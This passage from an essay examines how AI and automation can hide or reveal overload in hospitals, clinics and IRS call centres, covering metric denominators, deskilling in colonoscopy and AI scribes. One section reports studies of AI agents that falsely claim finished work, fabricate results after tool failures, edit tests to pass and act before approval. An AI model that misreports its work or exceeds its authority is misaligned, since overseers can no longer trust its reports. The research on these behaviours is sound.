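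On 26 January 2026 the IRS replaced level of service with the *assistor service rate*, which adds live chats to the old formula. For the 2026 season, the old formula gives 72.5% and the new one 72.6%. The new measure still leaves out calls that end with a voicebot, so it is no better at showing whether automation has relieved overload or hidden it.

The IRS planned a broader measure, the *customer response rate*, for 1 October 2026. It would divide the total number of calls, chats and paper cases that staff complete by the total number that arrive. In *MSP #3*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks this could work if it also measures whether staff solved the taxpayer's problem.

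The combined rate would at least include the paperwork, so the IRS could no longer ignore letters and keep a perfect score. But one answered call would count as much as one resolved identity-theft case, which takes an average of 600 days to close. If an employee can answer more calls in an hour than she can close cases, moving her to the phones would still raise the score, and a small number of very old cases would hardly affect it.

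Bisignano, who also runs the IRS, has announced three other measures: the average speed of answer, the share of callers who give up, and time spent on the line. Johnson and Holtzblatt ask how these will count someone who listens to an automated answer and then tries to reach a person. If the IRS follows Social Security's rule for callbacks, its average wait could fall as soon as more people accept them. The share of callers who give up would be useful alongside that average because it should rise when people lose patience with the queue, but it would also depend on how the IRS counts people who give up on a voicebot.

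In the latest outside assessment, the Treasury's inspector general found service generally good, with room for improvement on dropped calls and long holds. Glover (2026) reported the findings in June in *IRS Customer Service Call Line Issues Persist, TIGTA Says*.

### How better records can lower a hospital's failure rate

Software can also change the denominators of percentages that hospitals track. Failure to rescue, the share of patients with complications who die, depends on how many complications the hospital records. Suppose 1,000 people have operations, the hospital records complications in 100 of them, and 20 of those patients die. The hospital then buys software that drafts doctors' notes and suggests diagnosis codes, and the software picks up mild complications in 25 more patients, all of whom would have recovered anyway. The failure-to-rescue rate falls from 20% to 16%, although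 the number of deaths is the same.

| | Before the software | Same care, more recorded | Worse care, more recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a recorded complication | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Deaths | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Failure to rescue | 20% | 16% | 19.2% |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations | 20 | 20 | 24 |

In the second column, the rate has fallen by a fifth, but the number of deaths is unchanged. In the third, four more patients have died, perhaps because the ward is short of nurses, and the rate is still lower than before. The rate falls whenever recorded complications grow by a larger percentage than deaths, so a 25% increase in recorded complications would hide any increase in deaths of less than 25%.

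This can happen even if all 25 complications are real, and the fuller records could help the next doctor who treats those patients. American hospitals also have a financial reason to look for complications, because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays more for many admissions when the record lists one.

The last row of the table is a simple check. If failure to rescue falls while deaths per operation stay the same, better recording is a likely explanation. If software helps nurses catch and treat complications early, the hospital will also record more mild cases, but deaths should fall too. The check works only if the patients are similar in both periods, since a hospital that starts taking sicker patients could give better care and still have more deaths.

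Adjusting for how ill the patients are can make the problem worse. Suppose a hospital has 20 deaths, the same number a statistical model predicts from its patients' recorded conditions. If software adds diagnoses to the same patients' records, the model may predict 25. The hospital now appears to have 20% fewer deaths than expected, although its patients are no sicker and the same number died.

The distortion is largest while recording is changing, or when one hospital has the software and its neighbour doesn't. If every hospital used similar software for several years, their rates would become comparable again, though at a new level. A measure that counts only a few serious complications would be harder to dilute than one that counts every mild infection. These examples show that the arithmetic allows AI-written notes to hide deaths or short staffing, but they are not evidence that this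 has happened in real hospitals.

### When the score depends on the nurses' own records

Software can also change the estimate of how many nurses a ward needs. Newer software can calculate patients' scores from the electronic chart and update them continuously, instead of relying on nurses to score patients at fixed times. This saves nurses time and picks up patients whom the fixed-time counts miss. It also removes a source of suspicion, because managers know that a nurse who wants more help has a reason to score her patients high.

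But if the score depends on what nurses have written down, a staff shortage can lower it. Suppose a ward's patients need 100 hours of nursing in a day, but it has staff for only 85. The nurses leave some care undone and chart only what they did. If the software estimates need from the charted care, it may calculate that the patients needed 85 hours. The ward is 15 hours short, enough to trigger NICE's red flag for an eight-hour shortfall, but the software would report no shortfall. A manager who used the score to plan the next day's rota might schedule 85 hours again.

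This loop is an inference from how such a score would work, and its strength depends on the score's design. A score based on diagnoses, prescribed drugs and laboratory results would rely less on how much time nurses had to write. A score that uses how often nurses chart would be harder to interpret, because they may chart more when they are worried about a patient and less when they are too busy. Researchers have tested alerts based on the extra charting that may accompany worry.

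Nurses' unions in the United States have objected to software that scores patients' care needs from their charts, arguing that it misses needs a nurse can see at the bedside. Unions have an interest in scores that call for more staff, and hospitals in scores that call for fewer, so independent evidence is needed. Observers could assess how much care similar patients need on well-staffed and short-staffed shifts, including care that nobody had time to give. If the observed need is the same but the software's score is lower on short-staffed shifts, the score depends partly on staffing and understates need during a shortage.

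## Fewer people to notice and object

A nurse can object to a score that understates her patients' needs because she has seen something on the ward that the chart leaves out and will have to work the understaffed shift herself. If software replaces her, the hospital may lose that objection even if the software does her work.

### Leaving and speaking up

People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these *exit* and *voice* in a 1970 book about how firms and public services decline. Either can warn managers of a problem. When nurses leave, for example, it shows in the turnover figures, and when they complain, managers also learn what is wrong.

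But exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality would complain the most, but they are also often the first to leave if they have somewhere better to go. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly after it lost business to lorries. The customers with the most reason to complain had left, and the state covered the railway's losses, so neither complaints nor lost revenue forced it to improve. In his account, loyalty can help by keeping some of the people who care most around long enough to complain.

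Suppose ten nurses on a ward make ten complaints a month in total, and two of the nurses make six of them. If those two resign and the others complain as often as before, the ward loses 20% of its nurses but its manager hears 60% fewer complaints.

If the hospital hires two new nurses, complaints may rise again, because new staff can compare the ward with the last place they worked and haven't yet got used to its problems. If the hospital buys software instead, complaints stay low, and turnover also becomes less informative because there are fewer staff who could resign.

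The vacancy rate can also fall. A hypothetical hospital with 100 nursing posts and ten vacancies has a vacancy rate of 10%. If it abolishes five of the vacant posts because software now covers the work, the rate drops to 5.3%, with the same 90 nurses on the wards. The lower rate is accurate if the software does the work of five nurses. If it does the work of two, the vacancy rate has fallen by almost half but the shortage by only a fifth. Studies that track complaints before and after software replaces staff are hard to find.

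### Complaints from tired people

A nurse who complains about her workload is often reporting both her own exhaustion and her patients' unmet needs. Automation can end her exhaustion without meeting those needs.

Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, uses an AI agent called Sofiya to call patients before stent procedures, give them instructions and answer their questions. Nurses used to make these calls. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the head of the unit said Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. A nurse at the hospital testified to the city council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work.

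A nurse with too many calls to make might have told her manager that she was rushing people off the phone. Sofiya doesn't need to rush, so that complaint would stop because the problem was gone. But if Sofiya answered some questions badly, no nurse would be under strain and have reason to complain, and the patients might not know the answers were bad. This is an inference, not a finding about Mount Sinai.

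### What people notice while doing something else

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system had flagged possible sepsis, so the charge nurse told Hart to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

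This is Hart's own account, and the hospital said it couldn't comment on a specific case. The alert may have been right about sepsis. Having a person involved wasn't enough to prevent the mistake, since a person insisted on the fluids. But Hart was there, saw something his instructions didn't mention, and was willing to argue about it. A system that started the fluids automatically would have needed someone to think of the catheter in advance.

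Other nurses describe signs that the equipment was not designed to detect. In 2023 UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, tried a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said managers told staff it could help detect brain bleeds early. She objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking up, none of which the sensor measured. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, makes a similar point about software that relies on medical records, which often leave out how a patient walks or answers questions.

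UC Davis dropped the sensor after about a year. Beebe says nurses were spotting trouble in the sickest patients much faster, while the hospital says only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. The hospital could make that comparison because it had run the sensor alongside usual care. If it had cut nursing posts when it introduced the sensor, it would have had much less to compare the alerts with.

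Nurses may overestimate how accurate their intuition is, because people tend to remember the times they were right. Software can also find things that people miss. A doctor at Stanford reported that a tool for searching patients' records had found critical information buried in one cancer patient's file, which helped the team reach a diagnosis. So automation may reveal some problems while hiding others. The problems most likely to be missed are those that nobody records and that a person would notice only by being in the room.

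### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

People who remain on the job may still get worse at recognising trouble if software usually does it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

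In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, so the software was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

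| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less around the screen when AI was helping.

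The clinics could measure the loss only because the trial kept switching the AI off. A review of 20 randomised trials, which the researchers also cite, found that AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic's doctors lost 6 points of unassisted skill and its software added 8.1, detection would rise from 28.4% to 30.5%. Patients would be better off, and the manager would have no reason to suspect a loss of skill until the software broke down.

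There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall in Poland. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas. Alternatively, the doctors may have been busier and less thorough, in which case some of the apparent loss of skill was overload. Detection was also lower than before on the days with AI, though not significantly. This could mean AI only partly made up for the lost skill, or something else had changed at the same time. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

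In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. They don't think this is harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

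A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
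|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' results after the period with AI were about the same as before it.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians worked without it for the whole last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital would be most vulnerable during a short, unexpected breakdown of the AI. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and the margin of error for the experienced doctors leaves room for a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues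 cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline, although doctors' skills can change over three years for many other reasons.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling is a plausible risk of medical AI, but the evidence is too thin to establish it as an effect. None of these studies tested whether it extends to a nurse's ability to recognise a ward in trouble.

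### Can AI systems speak up instead?

An AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as files and email, could in principle report its own failures. Several groups have tested whether agents do this.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 AI models to review sets of files, for example to check a company's billing software for security flaws. Every model could process all the material at once. The researchers compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had read even one distinctive line of it.

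Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, the final report did one of three things:

| Final report after an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the review was complete | 53% |
| Did not mention the gap | 28% |
| Admitted the gap | 20% |

More capable models were no more likely to admit that their review was incomplete. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

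If a busy nurse doesn't file a form, a manager may wonder about the blank in the record. But if an agent reports unfinished work as complete, the record contains a false entry, which is harder to question than a blank.

The exact rates apply only to these five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that the share of failures in which agents claimed success ranged from 3% in one setting to 76% in another. Outside the laboratory, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, counted 679 cases in which an agent gave a false account of what it had done. In one, the agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one.

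An agent can give a false report without trying to deceive anyone. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents using one OpenAI model estimated on average a 73% chance that a finished programming task was correct, but only 35% of the tasks were. Asking agents to look for bugs instead of confirming correctness reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), when researchers deliberately made downloads fail, most agents did not mention the failure, and some made up an answer supposedly based on the missing file.

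Agents also don't always ask before acting. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces where other AI models played their coworkers. The agents passed 93% of the checks on technical work, 82% on telling the right people the right things in time, and 75% on staying within their authority. The best agent in the study twice offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it.

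People might be no better than the agents at telling the right colleague. Professionals who worked the same simulated days scored below the average agent on everything except discretion, where there was no clear difference. The comparison was unfair to the professionals, because they had to learn about an unfamiliar company while the clock ran at eight times normal speed. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a person in the job would always have told the right colleague.

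### Giving agents a way to report problems

Some failures go unreported for reasons that are easy to fix. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a result, or an excuse for not having one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response stated that it had failed. Adding one sentence to the agents' instructions that gave them a standard way to report a failure reduced these fabrications by about a factor of ten.

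Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents from eight models programming problems with faulty automatic tests that could reject a correct solution. An agent could cheat, for instance by editing the tests, or report the fault. Agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of 1,800 runs, but did so in their final answers in only 12%. Like the nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed, they often identified a problem without telling anyone who could fix it.

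Gomez then gave some of the agents a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority:

| | Runs with a report | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | – | 24% |
| Reporting tool | 16% | 15% |
| Reporting tool and a written policy against cheating | 26% | 5% |

Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault. But the agents had the tool only on faulty problems, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms. The instructions also told them that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, which probably accounts for some of the effect. Even with the tool and the policy, agents filed no report in about three-quarters of the runs.

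Companies already use simpler channels. At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, customer service software passes a chat to a human worker when the question is beyond the AI's abilities, and workers can also choose to step in earlier. In a field experiment described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), workers could on average make up for the AI's technical limits, though the chats took longer. When workers stepped in early, they could resolve the problem and undo some of the customer's frustration.

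A manager could use the number of transferred chats as a warning signal, because it should rise when the AI gets more questions that it can't answer. But each transfer only reflects one customer's chat, so the manager can't tell from transfers alone whether the workers who receive them have too many. To detect that, the system would also have to track how long customers wait after the transfer, or the workers would have to complain.

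### Reports without fear

Software's defenders can argue that it could report problems better than the staff it replaces. Nurses under-report because they are busy, used to the problem, or afraid of losing their jobs or annoying colleagues. A program doesn't have these limits and can file a report every time a check is late, at any hour. This argument is strong for events that software can detect reliably, such as missed time limits.

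Agents that describe their own work may not fear a manager, but training can discourage honesty much as a harsh manager does. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if the people or programs grading an agent can't see what it actually did, they may score an honest report of unfinished work lower than a false claim of success. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by its earlier model o3 and tried to correct it by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later OpenAI models in their study still gave misleading reports in 94% of incomplete reviews.

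Whoever runs the software also decides what it reports. A manager who is tired of alerts about late checks can raise the limit from 30 minutes to 60, and the number of alerts will fall with no change in care. She can discourage nurses from complaining, but she can't control what they report as precisely. There may be good reasons to cut alerts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and staff have to check every one. The hospital says it tests its systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

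A nurse's complaint also carries weight because she risks something by making it and because she could leave. Hirschman thought complaints worked better when people could credibly threaten to leave. Beebe, who represents her union at UC Davis, felt that managers treated nurses who questioned the chest sensor as resistant to technology, but the union's contract entitled her to a formal discussion with them. In January 2026, 15,000 New York nurses went on strike to demand safer staffing and workplace protections. A hospital can't easily run its wards during a strike, but its software will keep working however many automatic reports the hospital leaves unread.

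## How time saved by automation is filled with more work

Software that works well saves staff time, but this creates slack only if nobody fills the time with more work. *Going Solid* (Cook, 2005) applies to health care a rule credited to Larry Hirschhorn, that "every system always operates at its capacity". When people improve a system, for instance with new technology, they soon use the improvement to do more work or to work faster. In resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with strain and surprise, this is the *law of stretched systems*. It is a generalisation from experience, and "always" is too strong, since hospital planners usually try to keep some beds empty.

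### A clinic that adds four visits

A hypothetical clinic has ten clinicians. Each works 480 minutes a day, which is exactly enough to see 20 patients for 24 minutes each, including writing the notes. The clinic then buys an AI scribe, which drafts the clinical note from a recording of the consultation. Each visit now takes 20 minutes, leaving each clinician 80 spare minutes a day.

This slack can disappear without anyone deciding to use it up. A clinician who is running early agrees to see a sick child whose mother has just rung. The receptionist notices that the clinician has had free time all week while other patients wait a month for an appointment, so he starts booking them in. The manager sees more patients getting care with no overtime, and adds four visits a day to the standard schedule. The finance director, who has to pay for the scribe, is glad of the income. They all have good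 reasons, and the clinic ends up seeing 40 more patients a day without anyone having had to ask what would happen if the scribe stopped working.

| Extra visits per clinician | Minutes free with the scribe | Minutes short without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 48 |
| 4 | 0 | 96 |

During an outage, each visit takes 24 minutes again, so a clinician's 24 visits take 576 minutes, 96 more than the working day allows. Across the clinic, the shortfall is 16 hours, or two clinicians' working days. Measured overtime did not reveal this risk, because it was zero both before the clinic bought the scribe and after it added the visits.

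The clinic could also use the saved time to manage with fewer staff. If one clinician resigns and the manager leaves the post empty, the other nine can still see 200 patients a day with time to spare. In an outage, each would be 53 minutes short, even though the number of visits hasn't changed.

### Did clinics with AI scribes see more patients?

Studies of AI scribes now cover thousands of clinicians. The largest, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five American academic centres with 6,772 who did not. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) examined visits and billing at one of those centres, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), so the two results are not independent. *Use of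 an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 users at the University of Chicago with 478 other clinicians, weighted to make the groups similar.

Randomised trials have also tested AI scribes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 doctors in Los Angeles to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) gave 66 practitioners in Wisconsin a scribe at randomly assigned times. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) used observers to time nine clinicians in Singapore with and without a scribe.

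| | Time on notes | After-hours record-keeping | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 minutes less per 8 scheduled hours | No significant change | 0.49 more a week |
| Holmgren and colleagues | – | – | 0.80 more a week |
| Pearlman and colleagues | 16% less per appointment | No significant change | No significant change |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 9.5% less with one scribe, no significant change with the other | – | – |
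| Afshar and Baumann | About 20 minutes less per 8-hour day | No significant change without outliers | – |
| Tan and Heng | 15% less per consultation | – | No significant change in total time per patient |

Visit numbers did not detectably rise in Chicago. At the five centres, visits fell over the study both for clinicians with a scribe and for those without. They fell less among those with a scribe, a difference of about one visit per clinician every two weeks. In online discussions analysed in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, one clinician wrote that AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients". This evidence counts against the claim that clinics quickly fill saved time with more patients.

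But the scribes didn't save much time either. Sixteen minutes is 3.3% of an eight-hour day, and visits at the five centres rose by 1.7%. If all the saved minutes fell within clinic hours, extra visits would have used about half of them. This is a rough estimate, because clinicians write some of their notes in the evening. A rise of 1.7% might have been too small to detect in Chicago. UCSF reported that its extra 0.80 visits were a 2.8% increase.

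None of the five centres required clinicians to book more patients in exchange for a scribe. The studies therefore show what clinicians do when they can choose, and provide little evidence about clinics whose managers need extra visits to pay for the software. The most reliable estimates also cover only the first five months, and a receptionist's habit could take longer than that to become the standard schedule.

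Some evidence supports the first step in that process. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 263 clinicians before and after they used an AI scribe for 30 days. The clinicians' agreement that they could fit in an urgent patient rose from 6.2 to 6.7 on a ten-point scale. But their estimate of how many patients they could add did not change, and the survey had no control group.

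Clinicians also filled some of the saved time with work other than visits. At the five centres, total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the 16 minutes saved on notes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the difference checking notes, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results. Scribes may create some of this work, since a review reported by Medical Economics (2026) found that they write longer notes than clinicians do. In Singapore, clinicians' eye contact with patients rose from 70% to 77% of the consultation. If clinicians used to rush these parts of the job, patients are better off, even though the clinic has gained little slack.

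### More money from the same visits

A scribe can recover part of its cost without doctors seeing more patients. American insurers price medical work in *relative value units*, and doctors at UCSF who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. The increase came partly from extra visits and partly from slightly higher billing per visit. Insurers did not reject a larger share of the claims, but Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the doctors had provided more care, recorded it more accurately or overstated it. At the five centres, the gain was about $167 a month for each clinician with a scribe.

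*Policy brief*, an article on AI scribes and medical coding, argues that the business case for the scribes increasingly rests on this kind of revenue. That reliance may raise the cost of health care, and AI-assisted coding can distort hospital statistics. But the revenue also gives the finance director less reason to ask for four more visits a day.

### Less exhaustion from a similar workload

In the Wisconsin trial, 56.1% of practitioners had high work exhaustion without the scribe and 35.4% with it, a large improvement for about 20 minutes less writing a day. In Los Angeles, the scribe that saved no significant time still reduced exhaustion scores. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two scribes in random order. Burnout scores fell with both, while record-keeping outside scheduled hours hardly changed. However, the trial had no group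 without a scribe.

In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, the five-centre study's senior author said that the time savings were unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout. One possible reason is that listening to a patient while typing is tiring, which the minutes saved don't measure. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, clinicians' rating of the mental effort, hurry and work involved in writing notes fell from 7.1 to 4.5 out of ten.

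Enthusiasm for the software may also have affected the answers, since clinicians knew when they had a scribe. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or about an hour a week, according to computer logs. Most clinicians surveyed thought they had saved several hours a week, although the survey also included less frequent users. The study found no significant change in burnout symptoms. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled results from several studies and left open the possibility that a scribe would have no effect on burnout in a new setting.

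Feeling less exhausted is a real benefit to clinicians, even if they save little time. But if exhaustion falls by a third while the schedule stays almost as full, a manager who judges workload by burnout surveys will overestimate the clinic's spare capacity and might think it safe to add visits.

### Why evening work can be low while dependence is high

Clinicians who run out of time during the day often finish their records at home, which American hospitals call *pajama time*. The electronic record logs this work automatically, which makes it a convenient sign that a schedule is too full. An AI scribe could make that sign less useful, because it drafts notes before the patient has left, and notes are among the easiest tasks to put off until the evening.

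In the invented clinic with 24 visits, then, the evening log stays near zero even though the clinicians have no slack. If a visit runs over, a clinician may cut short her next conversation or approve a draft without reading it properly, and neither adds evening work. Drafts need proper reading because doctors in the Los Angeles trial said their scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors.

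This is an inference from how clinicians work, and the evidence so far gives it little support. If scribes were hiding this signal, after-hours record-keeping should have dropped, but in most of the studies it didn't change significantly. It did fall for some groups, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the five centres. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) also reports a drop of up to 16.6% at one hospital system. Such a drop could mean that clinicians are less overloaded or that the signal has become less sensitive. To tell which, managers would need to know how much free time clinicians have during the day and how long the same schedule would take without the scribe.

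If the scribe software failed and the clinic's staff still saw all 24 patients, writing up the notes afterwards, each clinician's evening work would jump from nothing to 96 minutes in a single day. The clinic would have depended on the scribe since adding the visits, but the log would show this only once the software failed.

Many real clinics would lose much less. Doctors in Los Angeles used their scribes in about a third of visits, and only about 32% of adopters at the five centres used one for at least half of their visits. Dependence looks greater in Wisconsin, where clinicians now use the scribe for 64% of the notes it could draft. Nearly all of the ten participants interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the scribe.

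The Wisconsin health system also used its AI scribe to replace most of its older virtual scribe service. The number of practitioners using the older service fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Paying for both services would be hard to justify, but in a long AI scribe outage, the health system might struggle to restore the old service for the other 215 practitioners. Neither visit numbers nor evening work would show that it had lost this backup.

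### When managers protect the saved time

Suppose the clinic's manager keeps the schedule at 20 visits and lets clinicians use the 80 minutes saved for phone calls, test results and a proper lunch. If the scribe goes down, visits take 24 minutes again, and the day is as full as it was before the scribe. The calls may have to wait until the next day, but nobody needs to stay late to see patients.

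A commentary on the five-centre study, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, warns that health systems may waste the benefit if they simply turn saved time into more visits, and notes that they could also gain financially by retaining staff and avoiding costly errors.

But protecting all 80 minutes means turning away the 40 extra patients the clinic could see each day. If people are waiting a month for an appointment, some may get sicker in the meantime. Adding two visits per clinician would let the clinic see half of those extra patients and leave 40 minutes free, but an outage would then cause a 48-minute shortfall.

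The manager could instead add all four visits but reserve them for routine check-ups that can wait. In an outage, postponing those visits would free the 96 minutes each clinician would lack. This would work well for a day or so, but after five days the clinic would have postponed 200 check-ups, as many visits as it used to handle in a day.

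## When automation makes overload easier to see

The automatic log of evening work didn't show how much the invented clinic depended on its scribe, but other automatic records have revealed problems that staff rarely reported. Staff at the two Australian children's hospitals reported about 1% of the serious prescribing errors that auditors later found. When staff report so few problems, automation can't do much harm by reducing those reports further, and it could reveal many problems that staff don't report.

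A computer that logs the time of every check records each gap without extra work from a busy nurse. This is the strongest argument against the worry that automation hides overload.

### Timing the checks

Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues used the log at the hospital in the south of England to test whether checks were late more often when wards were short of staff (*The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, 2019).

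The hospital's rules set the time of each patient's next check based on their early warning score. A patient with a score of 0 needed a check every 12 hours, and a patient with a score of 2 needed one at least every six. The researchers counted a check as late if the interval ran over by more than a third, and as missed if by more than two-thirds. For example, a check due after 60 minutes was late after 80 minutes and missed after 100.

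They matched almost 2.9 million sets of vital signs with 538,238 shifts worked by nurses and assistants.

| | All patients | Sickest patients |
|---|---|---|
| Late checks, including missed ones | 31.3% | 53.5% |
| Missed checks | 17.1% | 44% |
| Effect of one more nurse hour per patient per day | 1.7% fewer missed | 1.8% fewer missed |
| Effect of one more assistant hour per patient per day | 4.6% fewer missed | No detectable change |

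The log shows how much monitoring the hospital was missing more precisely than any survey could have. It is much less useful as an alarm for short staffing. An extra hour of nursing per patient per day is a large increase on a ward that averages 4.75 hours, yet it would cut missed checks among the sickest patients by less than one percentage point. Staffing on a typical ward varied by about 18% around its average, or about 50 minutes per patient per day. On a day that far below average, these figures imply that missed checks among the sickest patients would rise from 44% to about 44.7%, which is too small a change for a manager to notice.

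Redfern and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure can give early warning of staffing problems. They think most departures from the schedule have other causes. Nurses judge for themselves how often a patient needs checking, and they don't like waking people at night. Some patients are away from the ward having a scan. The schedule rests on expert opinion, because nobody has good evidence on how often to check. The rate of missed checks also ranged from about 5% on some surgical wards to 45% on a neurological rehabilitation ward, so a manager would learn more by tracking one ward over time than by comparing it with other wards.

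### What a blank in the record means

A time stamp may show when a nurse entered a reading rather than when she took it. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, explains in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that staff may wait longer to enter vital signs as a shift gets busier. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, warn developers not to assume that missing data means missed care. In their example, a nurse has just cared for one patient when another has an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. She may spend the next hour with the second patient, and the first patient's chart stays blank even though he received his care.

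Late checks and late charting can both be signs of overload, since a nurse who is an hour behind with her typing is short of time even if every patient has been checked. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a study of heart and lung intensive care, staff described falling behind with charting when they were busy and welcomed devices that transfer readings to the record automatically. These devices save nurses time and remove late charting as a sign of overload, but they also make missed checks easier to detect, because a gap in the record is then better evidence that nobody took the reading.

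Software that misreads a blank in a patient's record could cause harm. Rossetti (2026), in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*, describes a hypothetical patient who is due insulin before a meal. The meal hasn't arrived, so the nurse holds back the insulin and gives him crackers. An AI agent assigned to shorten hospital stays finds that the insulin is overdue and recommends the dose to a junior doctor, who gives it. The patient's blood sugar then becomes critically low.

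### Reading nurses' worry from their charting

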